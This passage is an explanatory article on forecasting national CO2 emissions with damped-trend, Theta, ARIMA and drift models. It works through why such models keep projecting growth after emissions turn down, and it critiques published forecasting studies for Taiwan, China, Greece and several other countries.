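The evidence for damping is good, but most of it comes from series unlike national emissions. Across the 1,001 series, most of which were monthly or quarterly, damping reduced the average percentage error from 19.7% to 17.9% at six steps ahead and from 24.8% to 21.7% at 18. In a smaller sample of 111 series, only about a fifth of the yearly ones had a fitted φ below 1, because most had strong trends. Damping made little difference to the accuracy of the yearly forecasts. National emissions are also yearly series with strong trends, so the fitted φ may often be close to 1, leaving the forecast almost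 as straight as Holt's.

### The Theta method

The Theta method, which Vassilis Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos published in 2000, averages two forecasts. The first extends a regression line fitted to the whole history. The second comes from doubling each value's distance from that line and applying simple exponential smoothing to the result.

In the example, the regression line rises by 3.7 a year, from 263 in 2020 to 300 in 2030. The actual 2020 value, 220, is 43 below the line, so doubling the distance puts the second series at 177. Simple exponential smoothing with α = 1 keeps that series at 177 through 2030, and averaging 300 and 177 gives a forecast of about 238.

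Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah later showed that the Theta method is simple exponential smoothing with a drift equal to half the regression slope. This gives the same number more directly: 220 + 10 × 1.85 = 238. The match with Holt's forecast at β = 0.05 is a coincidence. If emissions fell for another ten years at the same rate, Holt's slope would drop from 1.8 to about −0.1, while the Theta slope would drop only from 1.85 to about 1.1 because the regression line gives every year equal weight.

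Halving the slope, as Theta does, is a crude form of caution, but it has worked well. According to Gardner (2015), Theta was more accurate than the damped trend in the M3-competition, the only empirical study since 1990 in which any other method was. In Gardner's test on inventory data, smoothing with an undamped linear trend consistently overestimated demand.

### ARIMA

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. Its three parts correspond to the three numbers in the usual notation, ARIMA(p,d,q). The middle number, d, is how many times the model differences the series. The first, p, is how many past values of the differenced series enter the equation, and q is how many past forecast errors do. With one difference, the equation is:

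change(t) = c + φ₁ × change(t−1) + … + φp × change(t−p) + error(t) + θ₁ × error(t−1) + … + θq × error(t−q)

To forecast with ARIMA, software sets all future errors to zero, computes the next change, uses it to compute the one after, and adds the changes to the last observed level. The "integrated" in ARIMA refers to this last step, which reverses the differencing.

The φ terms make each year's change depend on earlier changes. Suppose a model has one such term, with φ₁ at 0.9, and changes that average 3 in the long run. A φ₁ of 0.9 is realistic because the correlation between one year's change and the next is 0.89 in the example. The constant c is then 3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3. The last change was −3, so the next is 0.3 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.4. Each further change is closer to 3, so the forecast falls to 213 in 2026 and then rises, reaching 215 in 2030. It eventually rises by 3 a year, as the drift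 forecast does, so the φ term only delays the return to historical growth.

Without the constant, the changes shrink towards zero instead (−2.7, −2.4 and so on), and the forecast for 2030 is 202. These numbers match the damped-trend forecast because the two models are identical when α and β are both 1.

The θ terms correct for past errors. A negative θ₁ means that part of last year's surprise was temporary and will reverse this year. This is also how simple smoothing works, and a short derivation shows the link. In simple smoothing, each value is the previous level plus an error, and the level then moves by α times that error. Between two years, the value therefore changes by the new error, minus the old error, plus the part of the old error that went into the level:

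change(t) = error(t) − (1 − α) × error(t−1)

That is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ₁ = α − 1 and no constant. Holt's method and the damped trend have equivalents too, which OTexts' *8.10 ARIMA vs ETS* lists with their parameters. In the notation used here, they are:

| Smoothing method | ARIMA model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | (0,1,1) | θ₁ = α − 1 |
| Holt's linear trend | (0,2,2) | θ₁ = α + αβ − 2; θ₂ = 1 − α |
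| Damped trend | (1,1,2) | φ₁ = φ; θ₁ = α + φαβ − 1 − φ; θ₂ = (1 − α)φ |

The random walk is ARIMA(0,1,0), and the drift method is the same model with a constant. According to Nau's *Introduction to ARIMA models* (2014), ARIMA(0,1,1) with a constant is simple exponential smoothing plus a fixed linear trend, which is also the form of the Theta method.

A study that compares Holt's method with ARIMA(0,2,2) is therefore comparing two ways of estimating one model. Any difference in accuracy comes from the starting values, the limits on the parameters or the fitting procedure. More broadly, ARIMA and exponential smoothing overlap only partly. According to OTexts, ARIMA is not the more general family, because smoothing methods with non-linear equations have no ARIMA equivalent. Many ARIMA models also have no smoothing equivalent, including all those that return to a fixed average.

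### Where ARIMA forecasts end up

At long horizons, the φ and θ terms matter less and less, and the shape of the forecast depends on the number of differences and whether the model includes a constant. R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R*, a repost of an article by Hyndman, lists the six possible cases. The last column here gives the example's 2030 forecast from the simplest model of each kind, which has no φ or θ terms.

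| Differences (d) | Constant | Long-run forecast | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | zero | 0 |
| 0 | yes | average of all past values | 189 |
| 1 | no | flat, near the latest values | 220 |
| 1 | yes | line with the average historical slope | 250 |
| 2 | no | line with the recent slope | 190 |
| 2 | yes | curve | 179 |

A model with one difference and a constant treats changes in emissions as fluctuating around a fixed average, so the forecast change returns to that average however long emissions have been falling. A model with two differences has no fixed slope to return to. It treats a change in slope as permanent, just as a random walk treats a change in level, and its forecast continues from the latest slope. If the model also has θ terms, the forecast uses a weighted average of slopes over several years instead, so it may not follow a recent turn. The Holt forecast of 238 is an example,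 since it is an ARIMA(0,2,1) forecast with θ₁ at −0.95.

The undifferenced model's forecast of 189 is very close to what a continued decline would give, but only by coincidence. It is the average of the index since 1980, so the model would still forecast a fall towards that average if emissions had peaked at 250 and stayed there. If a forecaster adds a fixed time trend, the model instead forecasts a return to the regression line, which is at 300 in 2030. That forecast treats the whole ten-year decline as a temporary departure from growth.

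A constant in a twice-differenced model makes the slope change by a fixed amount each year. In the example, the yearly change went from +5 to −3 over 39 steps, an average of about −0.2 per step. If the decline keeps accelerating at that rate, the index is at 179 in 2030 and falls below zero in 2054. Hyndman calls such curved trends particularly dangerous for forecasting, and his software doesn't allow them. It also limits automatic models to two differences. According to *13 ARIMA Models*, one reason for such a limit is that each extra difference makes the prediction intervals widen faster, until the forecasts are almost useless.

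When a model differences the series once, including or omitting the constant determines whether it forecasts 220 or 250, and programs handle the constant differently. In R, a programming language for statistics, the basic `arima()` command leaves it out of any differenced model. Hyndman's `Arima()` command lets the user add it, and his `auto.arima()` decides automatically whether to include it. Under the automatic setting described in Oracle's *ARIMA Constants*, the software omits the constant whenever the model differences the series. In Python, statsmodels' *Autoregressive Integrated Moving Average (ARIMA) Tutorial* adds the drift to an ARIMA(1,1,1) model by hand. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "ARIMA(1,1,1)" whether a published emissions forecast will level off or keep rising.

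### How software chooses the differences and the constant

*8.7 ARIMA modelling in R* describes `auto.arima()`, one of the most widely used procedures for fitting ARIMA models. The software first uses the KPSS test to choose d, the number of times to difference the series. The test's null hypothesis is that the series has no unit root and varies around a constant level. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the software differences the series and tests again, differencing at most twice.

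Other unit-root tests, such as the Dickey–Fuller test, start from the opposite hypothesis and keep it unless the evidence against it is strong. With a short series the evidence is often weak, so these tests lead to more differencing than the KPSS test does. For emissions, the KPSS test's tendency toward less differencing is a drawback, because stopping at one difference can make the forecast follow the average historical slope.

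Once d is chosen, the software fits a few starting models: ARIMA(0,d,0), (1,d,0), (0,d,1) and (2,d,2). It includes a constant unless d is 2, and for lower d it also tries ARIMA(0,d,0) without one. It keeps the best model and tries its neighbours, raising or lowering p and q by one and adding or removing the constant. It stops when no neighbour is better. The default settings in the source code, *R/newarima2.R*, limit p and q to five each.

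"Best" means the lowest value of a score called the AICc, the corrected Akaike information criterion:

AICc = −2 × log-likelihood + 2k + 2k(k + 1) ÷ (n − k − 1)

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the past data, k is the number of parameters it estimates and n is the number of values after differencing. A constant improves the fit at least slightly but adds a parameter, so the software includes it only if the improvement outweighs the penalty. Differencing changes the data that the likelihood describes, so the software can't use the score to choose d and needs a separate test.

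The KPSS test works with a running total of each value's distance from the average. In a series that stays near a constant level, positive and negative distances soon cancel out and the total remains small. The test statistic is:

sum of squared running totals ÷ (n² × estimated variance)

The variance estimate allows for the similarity of neighbouring years. If the statistic exceeds 0.463, the software rejects the hypothesis of a constant level at 5% significance.

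The index in the example has no constant level, so the software takes a first difference. The changes average 3. They are 2 above that average in each of the first 30 years and 6 below it in each of the last ten, so the running total of these deviations climbs to 60 by 2010 before returning to zero. The statistic is about 1.3, far above the threshold, so the software differences again, and the series then passes the test. With d at 2, the model has no constant, φ and θ terms add nothing, and the forecast for 2030 is 190.

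The automatic procedure detects the turn here, but the example is unrealistically easy because every year of growth is identical, as is every year of decline. Suppose random shocks also move the index by around 10 points a year, or 4–5% of its 2020 level, which is a lot for a large economy but not unusual for a small one. The shocks raise the variance and typically lower the statistic to around 0.4, just below the threshold, so the software will often stop at one difference.

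The software then has to choose whether to include a constant. For a random walk with shocks of this size, adding one typically improves the fit by about 4 points on the AICc scale and adds a penalty of 2.2. The software will therefore usually include it, and the forecast, apart from the effect of the shocks, goes from 190 to 250. With slightly different shocks, the software could leave the constant out and forecast 220. The underlying trend is the same in all three cases, with thirty years of growth followed by ten of decline.

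## Why the forecast keeps rising after emissions have turned

Drift, exponential smoothing and ARIMA models have no built-in bias toward growth. If the emissions index had fallen for thirty years and then risen for ten, the drift model would predict a decline. Russia is a similar case. Its emissions rose by 28 million tonnes a year between 2015 and 2024, according to EDGAR, but a drift model fitted to data from 1990 onward has a slope of −13 million tonnes a year, because the collapse of the 1990s outweighs the growth since.

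### Where the positive slope comes from

The drift slope depends on the mix of rising and falling years in the data:

slope = share of rising years × average rise − share of falling years × average fall

Since 1980, the index has risen in three-quarters of years, which gives a slope of 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 3 = +3 points a year. If the data start in 2000, the index rises in half the years and falls in the other half, so the slope is +1. If they start in 2010, it falls every year and the slope is −3. Emissions are falling at the same speed at the end of all three series.

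Most national records resemble the series that starts in 1980, with more growth than decline. The *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports that 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil CO2 emissions while growing in 2016–2025, up from 22 in 2006–2015. These 40 produce only 26% of world fossil emissions. The count excludes countries whose emissions fell because their economies shrank, but most countries are still not included, and at least 18 of the 40 were not among the earlier 22. If one of these 18 has data from 1970, only about ten of its 55 yearly changes come from the recent decline, and most of the rest are probably increases.

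### How many years of decline it takes

Suppose the index keeps falling by 3 points a year after 2020 and a forecaster refits each model every year. The table shows how many years after the 2010 peak each model's forecast stops rising. For Holt's method, α is 1 and the slope at the peak is 5, as before.

| Method | Years of decline needed | Index by then (peak: 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Holt, β = 1 | 1 | 247 |
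| Holt, β = 0.2 | 5 | 235 |
| Holt, β = 0.1 | 10 | 220 |
| Holt, β = 0.05 | 20 | 190 |
| Theta | 43 | 121 |
| Drift from 1980 | 50 | 100 |

The drift slope stays positive as long as the latest value is above the first one. The drift model therefore keeps forecasting growth until 2060, when the emissions index returns to its 1980 starting value of 100. An ARIMA model with one difference and a constant has the same problem at long horizons.

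Holt's method adapts sooner, but software often chooses a low β, which can delay the adjustment for decades. In a worked example from *Trend methods*, the estimated slope stays at 2.102 for the last five years, although the series fell slightly in one of them and rose by 2.8 in another. The forecasts therefore rise by 2.1 a year.

### How a slope error grows

If a forecast starts from the right level but its slope is too high by g points a year, the error after h years, leaving out new random shocks, is:

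forecast − outcome = (last value + h × estimated slope) − (last value + h × true slope) = g × h

If emissions continue to fall by 3 points a year, the drift model's slope of +3 is 6 points a year too high. After ten years, its forecast is 250 when actual emissions are 190, an error of 60 points. Holt's method with β at 0.05 has a slope of +1.8, which is 4.8 points a year too high, so its error after ten years is 48 points.

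In the first year the drift model is only 6 points too high, and ordinary shocks can hide an error that small. The error grows by 6 points each year, reaching 60 after ten years. Shocks partly cancel out, so their combined effect grows with the square root of the horizon. If they are typically 10 points a year, they add up to about 32 points after ten years. The slope error exceeds the effect of the shocks after about three years. A model can therefore do well in tests of one-year forecasts and still be badly wrong over a decade.

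US emissions are a real example of this. According to EDGAR's data, they rose by an average of 60 million tonnes a year from 1990 to 2005. Extending that trend from 2005 gives a forecast of 6,491 million tonnes for 2015, 26% above the actual 5,133 million. By 2024, the forecast would have been 52% too high.

About half of the 2015 error came from a trend that was already out of date in 2005. Emissions had fallen by about 8 million tonnes a year since 2000, but the growth of the 1990s kept the average slope at +60 million. The other half arose because the decline then steepened to 76 million tonnes a year. A forecaster who had used only the years since 2000 would have avoided the first half and still been 13% too high in 2015. Better use of the emissions data can reduce only the part of the error that comes from outdated growth.

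Much smaller changes in slope also matter over a long enough horizon. Castle, Hendry and Miller, in *Econometric forecasting of climate change*, simulated a random walk that grows by an average of 1% a year for 100 years and by 0.9% a year after that. The change is almost invisible in the yearly growth rates and shows in the levels only after about ten years. They then forecast the 90 years after year 110. The forecasts moved steadily away from the outcome when the model ignored the change in trend, but remained accurate when it included the change at the correct date. By the formula above, an error of 0.1 percentage points a year comes to roughly 9% after 90 years.

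The simulation gives the second model the date of the break, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, but it does show that the poor forecasts came from the slope and not from some other fault in the model. Castle and colleagues conclude that, for forecasts 50 or 100 years ahead, the trend matters much more than the other choices in building a model.

Castle and colleagues found a similar effect in real data on the concentration of CO2 in the air, which depends on accumulated emissions. A model with a single trend from 1862 to 2018 predicted more than 680 parts per million in 2100. Allowing the trend to change in 1966 and 1997 lowered the forecast to about 540. CSIRO puts the 2026 concentration at about 428, so the trend changes cut the predicted rise from that level by more than half. Both models failed some standard statistical checks, and the paper presents them as simple benchmarks, so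 neither number is a serious prediction for 2100.

### Percentage growth

A drift model fitted to the logarithm of emissions has a constant growth rate, so its forecast follows an exponential path. At the index's estimated rate of 2.0% a year, the forecast rises by 4.4 points in 2021 and by more than 9 points in 2060, while ordinary drift adds 3 points every year. The forecast reaches 484 in 2060, compared with 340 for ordinary drift and 100 if the decline continues.

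The error formula still works, with g now the error in the growth rate, but the result is a percentage. In an example from Castle and colleagues, emissions or any other quantity that grows by 2% a year will be about 2% above the forecast after five years if the forecaster assumed 1.6%. For larger errors or longer horizons, the percentage compounds:

forecast ÷ outcome = e^(g × h)

China's emissions grew by 518 million tonnes a year, or 11.3% a year, between 2000 and 2005. Extending that growth from 2005 as a constant amount gives 11.4 billion tonnes for 2015, 6% above the actual 10.75 billion. Extending it as a constant percentage gives 18.2 billion tonnes for 2015, which is 70% too high, and 47.8 billion for 2024, which is more than the whole world emits. Both forecasts use the same two data points, so the difference comes entirely from taking logarithms.

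It is hard to tell from a short series whether emissions are growing by a constant percentage or a constant amount. Over five years, growth of 11.3% a year looks much like growth of 518 million tonnes a year, especially with some noise. India's emissions have fitted constant percentage growth fairly well for over thirty years, and a forecaster in 2005 had no statistical reason to be sure that China's wouldn't do the same.

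### Why the prediction interval misses the decline

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, often 95%. A forecaster might hope that it would at least include a continued decline. For the drift model it usually covers two kinds of error:

- New shocks. If σ is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around their average, h independent shocks have a combined variance of hσ².
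- An imprecise slope. With T observations there are T − 1 yearly changes, so the variance of their average is σ²/(T − 1). Over h years this error multiplies by h, and its variance by h².

Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives the standard error of the forecast:

standard error = σ√(h(1 + h/(T − 1)))

(The textbook chapter *Prediction intervals* has T in place of T − 1, which makes almost no difference with 41 observations.)

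The yearly changes in the index are 2 points above their average in thirty of the years and 6 points below it in the other ten, so their standard deviation, σ, is about 3.5. The standard error of the 2030 forecast is 3.5 × √(10 × 1.25), or about 12.4. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 250, from roughly 226 to 274.

A continued decline would bring the index to 190, almost five standard errors below the forecast. If the shocks are normally distributed, the model gives an outcome that low a probability of less than one in a million, although emissions would only have to keep falling as they have for ten years.

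The interval is so narrow because the formula assumes that the slope never changes. It allows for some uncertainty about the slope, with a 95% range from about 1.9 to 4.1, but assumes that a single value applied throughout the past 40 years and will apply for the next ten. On that assumption, the decline since 2010 was ten unusually low draws around an average of +3, and the next ten should average about +3.

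Changing the first year of data changes the interval as well as the forecast:

| First year | Slope | Forecast for 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | +3 | 250 | 226 to 274 |
| 2000 | +1 | 230 | 199 to 261 |
| 2010 | −3 | 190 | 190 to 190 |

The last interval has no width because all ten changes are identical, which wouldn't happen with real data. But the three intervals would still disagree with real data, and none of them would account for the choice of starting year.

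Some software makes the interval even narrower. According to Hyndman's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (reposted on R-bloggers, 2014), R's `rwf()` command for drift includes the uncertainty in the slope, but fitting the same model with `Arima()` leaves it out. With `Arima()`, the interval for 2030 would be 228 to 272.

Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty: random errors, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process that produced the past data will continue. The drift formula covers the first two at most. A turn in emissions belongs to the fourth, which is the hardest to quantify because it depends on things like future climate policy. R-bloggers reports that in tests of exponential smoothing on data the models had not seen, intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained between 71% and 87%. Chatfield (1998) gives a related explanation in *Prediction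 Intervals*: forecasts of new data are often less accurate than a model's fit to old data would suggest.

A forecaster can sometimes see that an interval is unreliable. In *The forecasters' toolbox*, Buchwitz lists the assumptions behind such an interval, including that the model's past errors are uncorrelated, and advises checking them before trusting it. The drift model would fail this check on the index, because its errors are +2 for thirty years in a row and then −6 for ten.

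With random shocks of around 10 points a year, however, the pattern would be hard to see in 40 changes, and the model would usually pass. The interval would also widen to roughly 177 to 323, which would include 190 only because emissions vary so much from year to year. It would also include 310, which would be just as likely as 190 under the model.

### Forecasts that missed China's surge

When growth speeds up, g is negative and the forecast is too low. China's emissions grew by 123 million tonnes a year in the 1990s. Extending that slope from 2000 gives 4.3 billion tonnes for 2005 and 5.5 billion for 2015, which are 32% and 49% too low. Assuming growth of 4.2% a year instead gives 6.8 billion tonnes for 2015, which is still 37% too low. The data to 2000 contained no sign of China's entry into the World Trade Organization the following year or of the construction boom.

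Forecasters with much more information made the same mistake. Auffhammer and Carson (2006), in *Forecasting the Path of China's CO2 Emissions*, compared several published forecasts of average growth between 2000 and 2010. Three studies of China's energy use predicted between 4.1% and 5.0% a year. Scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) ranged from 2.6% to 4.8% for Asia as a whole. Even the highest of these rates, applied to EDGAR's total for 2000, gives less than 6 billion tonnes in 2010. China's emissions had passed 6 billion tonnes by 2005.

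Two of the studies used detailed models of the energy sector and assumed that policy would slow the growth. In Mongabay's *China's emissions growth 2-4 times greater than expected* (2008), Auffhammer says that forecasters had expected power generation to become more efficient as incomes rose. According to the article, other studies relied on national energy data from a decade earlier. So although these forecasts were not univariate, at least part of their error came from outdated information, as it does when a drift model averages in old years. Another part came from a wrong judgement about the future.

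Auffhammer and Carson instead used data from 30 Chinese provinces for 1985 to 2004. Provincial CO2 figures didn't exist, so they estimated them from official statistics on waste gas. They compared many models and repeated their forecasts for 2010 with the data ending in different years, which shows how much the forecast origin matters. The table gives results from two of their models, converted from tonnes of carbon to tonnes of CO2. The first model uses income and fixed differences between provinces and years. The second also uses the previous year's emissions in the province and its neighbours.

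| Last year of data | Income model, forecast for 2010 (billion tonnes) | Model with past emissions, forecast for 2010 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 2000 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 2001 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 2002 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 2003 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| 2004 | 6.3 | 9.0 |

With data to 1999, the second model predicted hardly any growth over the following decade. Five more years of data more than doubled its forecast, although the equation stayed the same. Auffhammer and Carson write that every model's forecast rose with each added year, but the forecasts from three of the six models in their table, including this one, fell when they added data for 2003.

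A straight line between EDGAR's totals for 2005 and 2015 puts China's 2010 emissions at about 8.5 billion tonnes. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because growth was slowing over the decade. Measured against 8.5 billion, the second model's forecast was 55% too low with data to 1999 and 6% too high with data to 2004. The three models that Auffhammer and Carson preferred gave between 9.0 and 9.7 billion tonnes with data to 2004, so all were much closer than the published forecasts.

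Some of that accuracy may be luck. Auffhammer and Carson assumed that the economy would grow by about 3%, 5% or 7% a year, but it grew faster, which would have raised their forecasts further above the outcome. They expected China to overtake the United States as the largest emitter by 2010, ten years earlier than others had predicted, but EDGAR's current figures put China ahead by 2005. In the published version, *Forecasting the path of China's CO2 emissions using province-level information* (2008), they still described the expected increase to 2010 as several times larger than the cuts required by the Kyoto Protocol.

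Forecasts for China could now err in the opposite direction. Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026) finds that the country's emissions peaked in March 2024 and have been on a plateau for more than two years. A drift model fitted to EDGAR's data from 1990 to 2024 adds 315 million tonnes a year and predicts 15.0 billion tonnes for 2030. If emissions stay at their 2024 level of 13.1 billion, the forecast will be about 1.9 billion tonnes too high. Starting the data in 2015 lowers the annual increase only to 264 million tonnes, because emissions also grew in most of the years since then.

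The plateau may not last. According to Carbon Brief, the trend depends on whether energy demand or clean energy grows faster, and growth in both slowed in 2026. If demand grows faster, the drift forecast could prove about right, and a model that had adapted quickly to the plateau would forecast too low.

### Declines that continue to zero

A model can also fail by extending a steep decline too far. Russia's emissions fell by an average of 75.5 million tonnes a year between 1990 and 2000. A drift model fitted to those years would have predicted emissions below zero from 2023, which is impossible for a total that counts only CO2 released. The decline stopped once the economy recovered, and emissions in 2024 were 2,009 million tonnes, whereas the model would have forecast −131 million.

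US emissions fell by 66 million tonnes a year between 2005 and 2024, and at that rate they would reach zero in about 2094. The past slope is poor evidence for this forecast, because the US, like Britain, can replace its coal plants only once. The forecast isn't absurd, though, since many governments want to reach net zero well before then.

Taking logarithms keeps the forecast above zero, because a constant percentage decline removes less each year as the total shrinks. Buchwitz illustrates this with a fifty-year forecast of falling egg prices, which flattens as it declines. For Russia, the log model gives a decline of 3.6% a year and a forecast of 690 million tonnes for 2024. This is still 66% below actual emissions, because the model continues the decline beyond the end of the collapse that caused it.

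## How these models have done on national data

Researchers usually test these models by fitting them to the early part of a country's record, forecasting the remaining years and comparing the forecasts with actual emissions. Average errors range from about 3% for the United States and Russia to more than 10% for Taiwan. For Bahrain, one method's error was nearly six times the error from assuming emissions wouldn't change. The design of the tests explains much of this range.

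### Taiwan after 2012

The broadest comparison is *Decade-long Emission Forecasting with an Ensemble Model in Taiwan* (Hung and Abdullah, 2025). Hung and Abdullah fitted their models to 46 values of Taiwan's CO2 emissions per person, from 1967 to 2012, and forecast emissions for 2013 to 2022. They describe ten univariate models and give results for nine, leaving out one that looks for repeating cycles.

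Holt-Winters is Holt's method with a seasonal pattern added, and SARIMA is ARIMA with one added. Yearly totals have no seasonal pattern to fit. The table also includes two new error measures. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, so large errors count for more. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, which puts it back in tonnes.

| Model | MAE (t) | MSE | RMSE (t) | MAPE (%) | sMAPE (%) | Largest error (t) |
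|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.778 | 4.881 | 4.695 | 1.733 |
| ARIMA (second entry) | 0.061 | 0.643 | 0.801 | 5.278 | 5.091 | 1.669 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 0.716 | 0.786 | 0.887 | 6.117 | 2.921 | 1.589 |
| Holt-Winters | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 7.665 | 3.672 | 1.363 |
| Auto ARIMA | 1.035 | 1.433 | 1.197 | 8.834 | 4.176 | 2.002 |
| Holt's linear trend | 1.056 | 1.587 | 1.261 | 9.003 | 4.231 | 2.207 |
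| Naïve | 1.152 | 1.873 | 1.369 | 9.822 | 4.593 | 2.392 |
| Theta | 1.254 | 1.936 | 1.391 | 10.615 | 5.679 | 2.367 |
| Drift | 1.243 | 3.101 | 1.761 | 10.636 | 3.672 | 3.238 |

The second ARIMA entry is probably SARIMA, and its MAE is probably a misprint for 0.61. The sMAPE column seems to mix two definitions. Some forecasters divide each error by the sum of forecast and outcome instead of their average, which halves the result. The values in the rows from simple smoothing to Theta are all about half the MAPE. The drift value is identical to the Holt-Winters value, so it may be a copying error. MAPE is safer for ranking the models, and ARIMA has the lowest at 4.9% and drift the highest at 10.6%.

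Hung and Abdullah explain that most of the univariate models assumed a linear trend and predicted continuous growth. They conclude that government policy, trade and industrial activity strongly influence Taiwan's emissions, so forecasting them requires more complex models.

Much of the error, however, comes from projecting growth that had already stopped. Worldometer's *Taiwan CO2 Emissions*, which republishes EDGAR's data, shows emissions per person rising from 2.65 tonnes in 1970 to 12.80 in 2007, then slipping to 12.33 in 2012. Although growth had stopped five years before the forecast origin, a drift model fitted to these figures still adds 0.23 tonnes a year and reaches 14.6 tonnes in 2022, when actual emissions were 12.1. Its average error is 8.7%, not far from the 10.6% in the table. Policy, trade and industry may well explain why growth stopped, but Hung and Abdullah didn't test this,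 since none of their models contains data on policy or trade.

On the same figures, repeating the 2012 value would have missed by only 2.3% on average, which beats every model in the table. Yet Hung and Abdullah report an error of 9.8% for their naïve model, which they define as repeating the last observation. They used a different dataset, with average emissions of about 11.7 tonnes in the test years, judging by their errors, compared with 12.5 in EDGAR's data, but a difference in level wouldn't make a flat forecast four times worse. They differenced the series before modelling it, so their naïve model may have repeated the last yearly change instead of the last level. That would produce a sloping line, with errors that grow over the decade. The study seems to lack a true no-change benchmark.

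### What the fuel-based models knew

Hung and Abdullah also tested models that use Taiwan's coal, oil and gas consumption. The best of these, a neural network (a flexible formula with many adjustable weights), had an sMAPE of 1.606%, compared with 4.695% for the best univariate model. The corresponding MAPEs were 1.6% and 4.9%.

Whether this was an equal contest depends on what the network knew about the test years. A forecaster at the end of 2012 doesn't know how much coal Taiwan will burn in 2020. Hung and Abdullah don't state where the fuel figures for the test years came from, and there are three possibilities:

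- The network received each year's actual fuel use. Fuel use nearly determines emissions, so the task was closer to converting fuel into CO2 than to forecasting.
- The network received actual values from the three previous years, which is the lag Hung and Abdullah chose. It then made ten one-year forecasts, while the univariate models made a single forecast ten years long.
- The network forecast its own fuel inputs from 2012 onward. Only this version would be a fair comparison.

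The results make the third possibility unlikely. Three of the other models normally forecast fuel use and emissions together, starting from the forecast origin. Their MAPEs were between 9.4% and 9.7%, about the same as for Holt's method. The neural network followed the year-to-year changes. Hung and Abdullah write that an ensemble built around it can predict "even the slightest fluctuations" in emissions. Nobody could have forecast the fluctuations of 2020 from data ending in 2012, so the low errors probably depend on information from later years.

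The ensemble averages the forecasts of the network and two other models, and has a MAPE of 1.4%. Hung and Abdullah chose these three models because they had the lowest errors in 2013–2022, then tested the ensemble on the same years, which makes its score look better than it would on new data. Fuel data also gave no general advantage, since seven of the ten fuel-based models with published results did worse than the best ARIMA model.

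### Five countries over about five years

*Time Series–Based CO2 Emission Forecasting and Energy Mix Analysis for Net-Zero Transitions* (Oyinlola, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower errors for some countries. The study used total emissions from 2000 to 2023 for Nigeria, the United States, China, Brazil and Russia. It used 80% of each series for training and 20% for testing, which leaves about 19 values to fit a model and five to test it.

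| Country | ARIMA, MAPE (%) | SARIMA, MAPE (%) | Holt-Winters, MAPE (%) | R² of the chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 9.37 | 9.41 | 6.35 | 0.803 |
| United States | 4.07 | 4.07 | 3.40 | 0.822 |
| China | 4.84 | 4.81 | 4.72 | 0.926 |
| Russia | 3.07 | 3.07 | 3.23 | −2.188 |

Brazil is missing from this table because the study has no usable result for it. Every number in the published error table for Brazil is identical to China's. The best model's average error is given as 510 million tonnes, more than the 478 million tonnes Brazil emitted in 2023. Oyinlola and colleagues mention the "shared numerical pattern" but still choose Holt-Winters for Brazil based on those numbers.

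The results don't include a no-change forecast, but the reported growth rates allow a rough estimate of its error. Nigeria's emissions grew by an average of 2.8% a year. If they had grown at exactly that rate in the test years, repeating the last training value would have missed by about 8% on average. Holt-Winters did a little better than that and ARIMA a little worse. For the United States, where emissions fell by 1.6% a year after 2007, the same calculation gives an error of about 5%, compared with 3.4% for Holt-Winters. The models probably beat a no-change forecast there by a modest margin.

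R² compares a model's squared errors with those of a flat line at the average of the test years:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors ÷ sum of squared distances from the test average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than a flat line at the average of the test years scores 0. Russia's −2.188 means that the squared errors were more than three times those of the flat line, even though the forecast missed by only 3% on average. Oyinlola and colleagues point out that this happens when emissions barely change during a short test. The comparison is also unfair, because nobody knows the average of the test years in advance. But the negative score is a useful warning that a MAPE of 3% can be a poor result for a country whose emissions are nearly constant.

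The high R² values are doubtful too. For the United States, an R² of 0.822 and an RMSE of 190 million tonnes imply that emissions in the test years had a standard deviation of about 450 million tonnes. Five values can vary that much only if they span at least 900 million tonnes. But according to EDGAR, US emissions fell by only about 500 million tonnes from 2015 to 2024. The R² may therefore include some of the years used to fit the model, where a high score is easier to get.

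The test years also suited the models. US emissions peaked in 2007, so most of the training data already showed decline, and the model only had to continue it. Growth in Chinese emissions had slowed by about 2013, well within the training period. Starting the data in 2000 also leaves out much of the earlier growth.

Oyinlola and colleagues then refit their chosen models to all 24 values and project emissions to 2060. This 37-year horizon is longer than the data record and about seven times as long as the five-year test, so the test can't show whether the projections will hold for decades. They report that the United States and China "maintain moderate declines", although they also found that China's emissions grew by 1.9% a year between 2014 and 2023.

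### Greece, where the decline continued

The best result for a univariate model on a falling series comes from *Forecasting Carbon Dioxide Emissions in Greece Under Decarbonization* (Tranoulidis, 2026). Greek emissions grew until the late 2000s and have since fallen by about half, as the economy shrank and power companies closed plants that burned lignite, a low-grade coal. Tranoulidis fitted an ARIMA(1,1,1) model to annual totals from 1960 to 2024 and reports a MAPE of about 6% for 2020–2024.

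The model follows the decline because it has no constant. Tranoulidis included one at first and dropped it when it turned out not to be statistically significant. A constant would eventually have brought back growth, since emissions are much higher than in 1960. The fitted equation is:

change(t) = 0.9404 × change(t−1) + error(t) − 0.7165 × error(t−1)

Rewriting the errors in terms of past changes shows that the model forecasts the next change by adding about 22% of the latest change, 16% of the one before, 11% of the one before that and so on, with each weight 28% smaller than the last. The five most recent years carry about four-fifths of the total weight, so the growth of the 1970s has almost no influence. In later years the forecast change shrinks by only 6% a year, so the emissions forecast is nearly a straight line.

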